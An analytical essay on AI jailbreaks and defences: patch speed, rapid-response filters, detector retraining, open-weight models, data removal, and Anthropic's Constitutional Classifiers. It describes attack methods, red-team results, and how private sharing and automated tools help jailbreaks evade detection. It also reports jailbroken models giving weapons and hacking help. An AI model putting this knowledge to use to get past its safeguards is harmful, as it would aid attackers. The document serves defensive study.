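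This arrangement resembles a wrapper service, with the fighters as its customers. It also shows that people can teach each other to jailbreak models directly, without leaving posts for researchers to count.

The interviews are also limited because they rely on the memories of 27 people who left the group, and some of the requests they described were for general information that a model might provide anyway. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would beat the latest safeguards. In November 2026, however, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This suggests that newer safeguards have not solved the problem, though obtaining a plan is different from carrying out an attack.

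### Whether average demand matters

The forum study shows that the typical cybercriminal gets little from jailbreaks. How reassuring this is depends on how the harm is distributed among users:

expected harm = number of users × chance that each causes harm × damage in each case

In fraud and harassment, many people each do a limited amount of damage, so the total harm depends heavily on the number of users and their average success. To use invented numbers again, if 500 fraudsters each steal $1,000 with the help of a jailbreak, and a patch leaves only 50 able to use it, losses fall from $500,000 to $50,000. Even a safeguard that only annoys people can be worth having, because many of them will give up. Hughes and colleagues recommend that policymakers not panic about hacking, and they consider AI-assisted harassment more urgent.

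With weapons, a single group could do most of the harm. Suppose 499 of the 500 users are curious or incompetent and the other is a trained terrorist cell. The average would still matter if a patch stopped users at random. A patch that stopped 90% of them would have a 90% chance of stopping the cell, and expected harm would fall as much as in the fraud example.

The most dangerous users are probably also the hardest to stop. A cell with trainers, spare accounts and plenty of time might get past the patch four times out of five. The number of users would still fall by about 90%, but expected harm would fall by only 20%. The patch would look equally successful on the forums in both cases. Hughes and colleagues say that safeguards can't deter motivated attackers without other security measures.

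Large-scale hacking falls in between. The ShinyHunters cases suggest that a few capable people can harm hundreds of companies, so the average forum member's failures are weak evidence about total damage. But hackers usually need many separate exchanges with a model, which makes them easier to detect.

A small group, like an attacker working alone, has to put in all the effort a private jailbreak requires rather than a share of it. A broad defence directly increases that effort. A patch makes the group repeat it, unless its trainers can easily supply a replacement or someone has posted one publicly. Making public jailbreaks scarce could therefore hinder even a determined group, if its trainers depend on them.

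The benefit of a broad defence also depends on the weapon. Boko Haram's reported uses involved conventional weapons, and someone who wants to fix a captured weapon may need only one or two answers, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. A chemical or biological weapon would probably require many more kinds of help. HSToday reports that some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, and AI Frontiers describes some as unequivocally willing to use chemical or biological ones. For a group like that, it matters a great deal whether one jailbreak is enough for the whole project.

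## How quickly known jailbreaks are patched

A company can patch a jailbreak by retraining the model or by retraining a classifier that screens requests. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues point out. A company can retrain a small classifier every week, or even every day. Wider use of such classifiers may be one reason public jailbreaks now seem to last days rather than months.

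### Patching a technique from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) make the best case for patching. They were pessimistic about building a defence that nobody could break, because people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and a decade of research on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had made little progress. So they asked how much a company could achieve after seeing a single successful jailbreak.

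Blocking only the exact prompt would do little, because users can reword it. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model write 1,000 variants of each jailbreak technique. They showed the model the observed jailbreak, asked it to summarise the technique, and then had it apply that technique to a different harmful request. They then trained a filter on the variants, and included ordinary harmless requests so that the filter would not simply learn to block more of everything.

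The team tested the method with six published jailbreak techniques on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A filter made by Meta checked each request before it reached the model. After the team trained this filter on one example of each technique, the success rate of those techniques on new harmful requests fell by 99.6%. The team also altered each technique, as an attacker might after a patch, and the success rate of the altered versions fell by 93.6%. With these reductions, a technique that originally worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% if altered.

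When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the one observed jailbreak, the original and altered techniques succeeded 12% of the time on average. When they trained it on 1,000 variants of each, that rate fell to about 1.3%. A simpler method that looked for telltale text patterns also did well against the original techniques, but considerably worse against the altered ones.

False positives rose only slightly, but the researchers used harmless requests from the same collection of chat logs to train and test the filter, and they acknowledge that this probably helped. A company's real users might ask for things that weren't in the filter's training data.

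This kind of patch shortens a jailbreak's lifetime and also makes the next one harder to find, since attackers have to come up with a new technique if rewording no longer works. OpenAI's patch of November 2023 seems to have lacked this advantage, since automatic rewording restored most of the best prompt's success in fewer than ten tries. The comparison favors Peng and colleagues, though, because the rewording tool in the 2023 study kept trying until something worked, whereas they did not adapt their altered techniques to the filter. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how a company generates its patches might be able to design jailbreaks around them.

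They also name some conditions for patching to work. The company must be able to notice a new jailbreak and update its filter quickly, and no single answer can be enough to cause a disaster. Patching is more promising if a harmful project takes a long series of exchanges, because the company has time to interrupt it. It also helps if people first use a new jailbreak for something trivial, such as making a chatbot swear, because the company may notice it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

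### How a detector gets worse with age

Peng and colleagues tested one round of patching, while Piet and colleagues simulated ten months of patching. The simulation used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from JailbreakChat using its votes, and took the other 900 from Shen and colleagues' collection after checking them by hand.

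A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated got steadily worse. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Even a 5.5% miss rate matters because people share the jailbreaks that get through.

Retraining the detector every week recovered almost all of the loss. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the detector retrained weekly caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained. Surprisingly, nobody had to label the new data. Each week, the existing detector sorted the new prompts into jailbreaks and harmless requests, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. This worked as well as using the true labels.

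The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version of the classifier to recognise most of the next week's attacks. Frequent retraining mattered more when the researchers started with one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month. With one week of data, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while monthly retraining caught 95.6%, barely more than the 95.5% caught without retraining. With a month of data, monthly retraining performed as well as weekly retraining by the end of the period.

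Real jailbreaks probably change faster than the ones in this data, because most of the simulated attacks follow JailbreakChat's votes, which favour older prompts. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. The 99.7% is therefore best read as what retraining can achieve against people who copy old jailbreaks, a group that includes many users.

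Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, most blocked requests could be harmless if jailbreaks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are jailbreaks. The detector would catch nearly all 100, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless requests, so roughly ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. The experiment had one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, so this problem hardly arose. In real use, false positives might also spoil the automatic labelling, because most of the new training examples labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. A company could have people check a sample, but that would bring back some of the cost that the method avoids.

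### What a company has to see before it can patch

Both methods need examples to start from. Someone may report a jailbreak for a bounty or post it publicly. Otherwise, the company has to find it in its own traffic. Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to find new jailbreaks in that traffic.

The system starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it came with. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and flags the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five types of harm. The test would usually miss narrow jailbreaks, which stop working when the request changes. Universal jailbreaks are therefore easier to identify automatically, which helps defenders slightly.

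To see how the two systems would handle new kinds of attack, the researchers tested them on AutoDAN and GCG, two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in the 2023 data.

| Share of all attempts caught | Detector retrained weekly | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the 2023 data | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% |

At the 1% false positive rate in the first row, the retrained detector was clearly better at recognising familiar jailbreaks but nearly useless against unfamiliar ones. Active monitoring was better at finding new types, but 1% is a lot of false positives for a busy service, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to block requests. Active monitoring could also miss a calm, accurate answer about a weapon, because its first step relies on a tool that detects obviously toxic text.

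Piet and colleagues aren't very worried about missing the first use of a new jailbreak because, they argue, the system will soon catch a later use if the jailbreak works and becomes popular. That is reasonable for public jailbreaks, but it means people who share a jailbreak privately can expect it to last longer.

Suppose monitoring detects one in every 1,000 successful uses (again an invented figure). If 500 people each use a public jailbreak five times a day, the company will detect the jailbreak after about ten hours on average. If five friends use it equally often and tell nobody, detection will take 40 days on average. A person working alone on a project that requires 60 answers would have only about a 6% chance of being detected before finishing.

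The example treats every use as a separate chance of detection, but a monitor that misses a technique once may well miss it every time. Even a popular jailbreak would then survive until someone reported it. Private sharing also makes the company less likely to learn of the jailbreak, because it cannot read about it on a forum and group members who claimed a bounty would lose something useful. The Discord users who asked each other in 2023 not to post their prompts publicly seem to have understood this. A company can therefore measure how fast it patches known jailbreaks and still have little idea how long the others last.

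### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Companies don't always patch publicly known jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's May 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then tried three jailbreaks. Somebody had posted one of them on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes.

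| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for V3.2 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second jailbreak | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third jailbreak | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every domain. The jailbroken model also performed nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

The perfect record on direct requests shows how misleading a simple safety test can be. DeepSeek could have found the problem before release by running known jailbreaks against the new model, which would have taken little effort. It is unclear whether DeepSeek tried to fix this jailbreak and failed, or never tried.

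Nobody can patch released copies of an open-weight model, and Struppek and colleagues connect the failure to this. But it does not explain this result, because they ran all their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have put a filter in front of the model, as a company with a closed model could.

Patching this one jailbreak would also have achieved very little, because an attacker could have found another with nearly the same success rate in 45 minutes instead of 15. An amateur might take longer than FAR.AI's researchers, but they say low-skill attackers could find all three jailbreaks. Patches are worth much more when the next jailbreak is hard to find, so a developer whose model can be jailbroken in under an hour should probably work on making jailbreaks harder to find first.

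### Why nobody can patch a downloaded model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, it runs on their own computer without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, but a person with a working jailbreak has no reason to download it. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it.

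The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is also concerned about this loss of control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for open-weight models with dangerous abilities. AISI's testers barely needed jailbreaks. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got round this by asking again a few times.

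In the cost model, a jailbreak for a downloaded model never expires, so the number of people who share its cost can keep growing. If the $10,000 jailbreak in the earlier example stayed useful for years and reached 50,000 people instead of 500, the cost per user would fall from $20 to 20 cents.

However, many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. The largest models need very expensive hardware, so most of their users rent access, and the host could add classifiers and ban accounts. A determined user can choose a host that does neither, but casual users may not bother.

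Open-weight models also limit what patches on closed models can achieve. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, blocking a jailbreak on a closed model keeps a given level of hacking help from attackers for perhaps half a year, until they can get it from an open-weight model that nobody can patch. That delay still gives the owners of vulnerable systems time to fix them.

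### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that can't repair a model after release can try to limit the model's dangerous knowledge beforehand. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, did this for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot did not want its open-weight models to exceed the hacking abilities of the best existing AI.

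Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version it had trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an attack that would let it run any code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight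 models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot avoided setting a new record for open-weight models on this test. But the cuts removed less than ten of the 57 percentage points that the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, so Maier seems right to call the reduction modest.

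One reason may be that hacking mostly requires general programming skill. Another is that, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, the new model is Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training, so the cuts probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned about security.

AISI, an outside tester, later ran K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The cuts clearly did not keep K3.1 Pro far from the frontier. They may still have helped a little, since AISI's results don't show how the version without the cuts would have performed.

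In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they added the same short piece of text to each request. The text worked in all the threat domains they tested, so it is a universal jailbreak by most definitions. Moonshot can't patch it on the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

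Removing data still has an advantage over patching, because it works against every jailbreak at once, including those nobody has found yet. No prompt can get a model to use a skill it doesn't have. But people who would use the skill well can't use it either. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may be worse at this too. Someone with enough money could also retrain the downloaded model on hacking data. Removing more data might work better for subjects like biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps less with widely useful skills like programming, but Moonshot's test does not cover those subjects.

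### How patching software differs

The usual problem with patching ordinary software, such as the browsers that exploit kits attacked, is that users delay installing published fixes. In the meantime, attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how quickly known flaws are patched on Android phones, whose software is based on the Linux kernel. They gave AI agents the published fixes for 152 Linux flaws and asked them to attack Android systems that did not have the fixes yet. The agents triggered 38 of the flaws from an ordinary app and built working attacks for 17 of them. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach two models of Google's Pixel phones. That median is based on only eight cases, but even if the true delay were several times shorter, attackers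 would have had plenty of time.

When a company hosts its own AI model, users don't have to install a patch and the company doesn't have to publish it, so attackers can learn about it only by testing what the model blocks. Patches reach open-weight models less reliably than they reach phones, most of which do get the update eventually.

| | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model | Pixel phone |
|---|---|---|---|
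| When a fix reaches users | At once | Never, unless they switch to a new version | After about six months |
| Can attackers study the fix? | Only by testing the model | Yes, if the developer releases a new version | Yes, the Linux fix is public |
| Effect of the fix | Lowers the success rate | Lowers the success rate in the new version | Usually removes the flaw |

Jailbreak patches for hosted models are harder to verify than software patches. A programmer who fixes a software flaw can usually point to the faulty line and show that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak has no faulty line, so the developer can only measure how often the technique succeeds before and after the patch. Even Anthropic's patch for the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026, a good one by this measure, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, not all.

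It is hard to measure whether a jailbreak has been patched. *PatchBench* (2026) is a collection of jailbreaks for testing fixes that alter a model's internal workings. It includes only cases in which the model gave usable harmful help, because with a vague or borderline answer it is difficult to tell whether a patch has removed anything. It also tests for damage to the model's behaviour on similar prompts, since a fix that made the model refuse all of them would look completely successful if only jailbreaks were counted.

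Jailbreaks that survive a statistical fix can also be reusable. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the altered techniques kept about 6% of their original success. If the remaining successes come from particular wordings that the filter fails to recognise, rather than from chance on each attempt, anyone who finds such a wording can share it, and it will keep working until the next patch. But an attacker has to find one first, and each failed attempt on a hosted model gives the company another chance to notice the account.

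A newer version of a model may also lose resistance that an older one had. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the same types of attack on several Claude models. The type that takes the least effort, a single attempt with no refinement, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1. These figures cover a family of attacks, so they do not show that any particular patch stopped working. But software companies routinely rerun tests for old bugs before each release, and AI companies have at least as much reason to do the same with old jailbreaks.

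## Classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers from a written description of what the model must not help with, whereas a patch starts from a jailbreak that someone has already found. The classifiers therefore have a chance of blocking a technique that nobody has seen before. They are the best-documented example of a broad defence, and Anthropic has published the results of long attempts to break both versions.

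The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is based on what a novice would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. According to Anthropic, the novice would need detailed answers covering nearly every step, and those answers would have to be reliably accurate because a novice can't check them. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, while one that works for six questions out of ten leaves the novice stuck on the other four.

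Anthropic illustrates the point with a project of N steps. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and a single failure ruins the project:

chance of success = 0.6^N

An attacker with a 60% chance of success at each step has an 8% chance of completing five steps and about a 1 in 27,000 chance of completing twenty. Anthropic's version of this calculation also allows for partial answers, and the company offers it only as an illustration. It probably overstates the strength of the defence, because an attacker who fails at one step can try again, look in a textbook or ask another company's model. Still, the more steps a project has, the more an attacker benefits from a single technique that works for all of them.

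### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without an allowed list, the classifiers would block harmless questions far more often.

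A language model that was never trained to refuse requests then writes example questions and answers for every category. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, and has an automated attacker invent more. It adds a large pool of harmless requests from contractors and trains the classifiers on all of these. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and run the process again.

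The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the model's answer while the model was still producing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. It cut the answer off as soon as

p(complete answer is harmful | text so far) > threshold

A lower threshold stops more of the harmful answers, but also more of the harmless ones. The user keeps whatever appeared before the cut-off, so the classifier has to recognise a dangerous answer early.

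### The first version, 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 actively participated. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system worked and, for most of the programme, could revise a report once after learning which answers had counted, which is help a real attacker would not get.

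Participants spent about 4,720 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on their own accounts of their time and may be too high. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had more than five. Many of the best reports owed their scores more to exploiting the automatic grading than to beating the classifiers. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a fault in the set-up, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

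In a sample of the participants' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model that had only its trained refusals. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical system for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a much longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of real conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

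Anthropic then challenged the public to break the system. It acknowledges that participants found one universal jailbreak, and it paid $55,000 in prizes. The only version that had survived a long attack by people was therefore the one that refused almost half of ordinary requests.

### The second version, 2026

When Anthropic tested the first version further, it found that many of the weaknesses came from classifying requests and answers separately. A harmful answer can be classified as harmless when the classifier's input doesn't include the request.

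The jailbreaks that exploited this also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. An attacker can therefore beat the classifiers and still get bad answers, which the simple cost model doesn't account for. Anthropic doesn't rely on this effect, because its size varied a lot between jailbreaks and attackers could probably find ones that do less damage, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers already have.

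The new version, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026. Anthropic first replaced the two separate classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Anthropic then added a cheaper first classifier that passed only about 10% of traffic to the more accurate exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

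Finally, Anthropic replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. By Anthropic's estimate for one mid-sized open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a harmless answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines two scores:

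final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beats either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. A jailbreak that fools one may not fool the other.

Anthropic had red-teamers try to get each design to answer eight forbidden questions. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

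| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. The final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, so overhead is no longer much of a reason to leave it out.

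The refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt first version in the table. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure comes from the 2025 system, which had different rules and thresholds. The 0.05% rate is still low, at one refusal in 2,000 requests.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because so few attempts succeeded. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the two-stage design's rate they would have found 1.7, so the result does not show that the final version is harder to break than the two-stage design. The comparison with the first version is more convincing when the three newer designs are pooled. Together they had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, while the first version had 13 in 695,000.

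Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. If finds come at a steady average rate, then

chance of finding none = e^(−hours spent ÷ average hours per find)

If testers needed an average of 580 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be 5%. The test is therefore good evidence that people like these testers would need more than about 580 hours of combined work, on average, to find one. It is weaker evidence about stronger attackers. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort, though the bounty participants had found none.

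### The UK AI Security Institute's results

AISI's testers are among those stronger attackers. By December 2025 they had broken every system they had tested, though some had begun to take hours instead of minutes. Davies shows that this progress was uneven. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

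Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. In a contest his team ran with Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 without its added safeguards fit this. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, despite being more capable than most of them. If robustness depends on deliberate investment, each company must decide which dangers to invest in guarding against.

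AISI also helps developers fix what it finds. Anthropic says that British and American government testers developed a universal jailbreak against its safeguards, which led it to rethink their design instead of just patching that one technique. Finding a single jailbreak can therefore help developers improve a broad defence if it reveals a weakness that other jailbreaks would share.

In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its new classifiers, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that this technique began a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

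Six hours is close to the seven that AISI needed for a well-defended system in 2025, so the GPT-5.5 result alone doesn't show that discovery has become easier. Perhaps attack and defence improved at about the same rate. Automation might still make jailbreaks cheaper to find, because people can share a tool that finds them as well as the jailbreaks themselves. Once the first user has paid to build the tool, others pay only to run it. A patch that stops one jailbreak would then achieve less, since the same tool could soon produce another.

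AISI also made early progress against Claude Fable 5. CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The two accounts can both be true if AISI's jailbreak covered too few kinds of hacking to meet that definition.

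### Classifiers for hacking

The Fable 5 classifiers apply the same two-stage design to a new domain, harmful hacking. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic collected examples of harmful requests, expanded them with jailbreaks and gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. When the classifiers flag a request, Fable 5 usually hands it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes false positives less annoying because the user still gets an answer.

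In a test where the model tries to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Each attempt could run for up to 300 turns, and the classifiers flagged them after an average of 27. Few people could finish such an attack in 27 turns, but a user might learn something useful before the classifiers react. Anthropic concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

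In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported similar results from outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got a complete working attack by also using a weaker model, which supplied the critical parts, while Fable 5.1 gave only help that Anthropic's rules allow. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

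These results are encouraging, but the test was short. If a universal jailbreak takes 25 hours to find on average, a tester would almost certainly find one in 74 hours. If the average is 100 hours, the tester would miss it nearly half the time.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, an independent evaluation, used automated attacks on a much larger scale, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. It reports that the models stopped nearly all attempts to disguise a request in some fixed way, and that most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. This is reassuring about jailbreaks copied from forums, since a copied prompt is fixed, but less so about people who can run attack software.

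OpenAI has also moved towards broad defences, using automated red-teaming to look for universal jailbreaks and extending GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover the ones it found. It added classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, read the model's internal activity. For GPT-6 Astra, it concentrated on the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

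OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. This should prevent the kind of failure FAR.AI found at DeepSeek, where an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on a new model. But a fixed set of tests can't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new jailbreak, and AISI's hours are more informative about that.

### Harms the classifiers don't cover

Classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks protect only the domains their developer has chosen. Anthropic's classifiers first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and those for Fable 5 also cover hacking and a few other areas. The hacking classifiers do not cover cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics and does not consider others harmful.

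Much of the business that Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums falls outside these domains. A company could write a constitution for fraud, but many scam messages look like honest advertisements, so it would be hard to specify what the classifier should block. For these harms, account bans may work better than screening individual requests.

Hacking has a milder version of the same problem, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, argues that removing some of the abilities that alarmed the US government in Fable 5 would make the model worse at repairing software. Rules for chemical weapons are easier to write, since few people have a good reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in quantity.

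A few users can also be refused often even when the average refusal rate is low. In the first version, the extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. In the second, Anthropic found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. For example, if 1% of all requests concerned chemistry or biology and every false positive fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for those requests, enough to make some researchers switch to another company.

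Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless hacking-related requests as a safety margin. It reduced these false positives for Fable 5.1, but still expects the classifiers to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking. As models improve at hacking, Anthropic may have to keep choosing between blocking more harmless requests and accepting more risk.

### Whether narrow jailbreaks stay cheap

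In the cost model, breaking up universal jailbreaks gains little if narrow ones are easy enough to find. The 2025 bounty gives some idea of the difference in effort. More than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, while only four did so for the hardest. Dividing the estimated 4,720 hours by these counts gives roughly 160 hours per success on the easiest question and 1,200 on the hardest. A narrow jailbreak probably took much less time than this, because participants were working on all ten questions at once and had no reason to stop at one.

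So even against a system that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, a person who needed only the easiest answer had a fair chance of getting it, but there was no known way to get all ten. This is roughly what a broad defence is supposed to achieve, but it makes a single "success rate" for the system misleading. Anthropic recommends testing with questions that an attacker would really need answered.

In tests of the rebuilt first version, testers needed about 53,000 attempts for each high-risk jailbreak, which might answer only six of the eight questions. They needed about 174,000, roughly three times as many, for each one that answered all eight. Both figures are for fairly broad jailbreaks. Anthropic didn't report how many attempts it took to get an answer to just one question, which is the most important input to the cost model.

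Anthropic's classifiers protect best against projects with many difficult steps, such as making a biological weapon, and least against those that need only one dangerous answer.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic predicted in a June 2026 statement that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, despite its classifiers. For Fable 5, the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to monitor usage so that it could quickly stop any that succeed. To make this possible, it began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days, which it admits has hurt it with customers.

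This seems a reasonable aim, and the published tests probably understate how hard it would be for a real attacker to find a jailbreak. Authorised testers don't have to worry about losing their accounts, and Anthropic gives bounty participants free access. The one high-risk jailbreak of the final 2026 system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. If Anthropic closed an account after every 100 suspicious requests (an invented figure), a real attacker would have needed about 34 accounts, and each closure would have given the company another chance to study the method.

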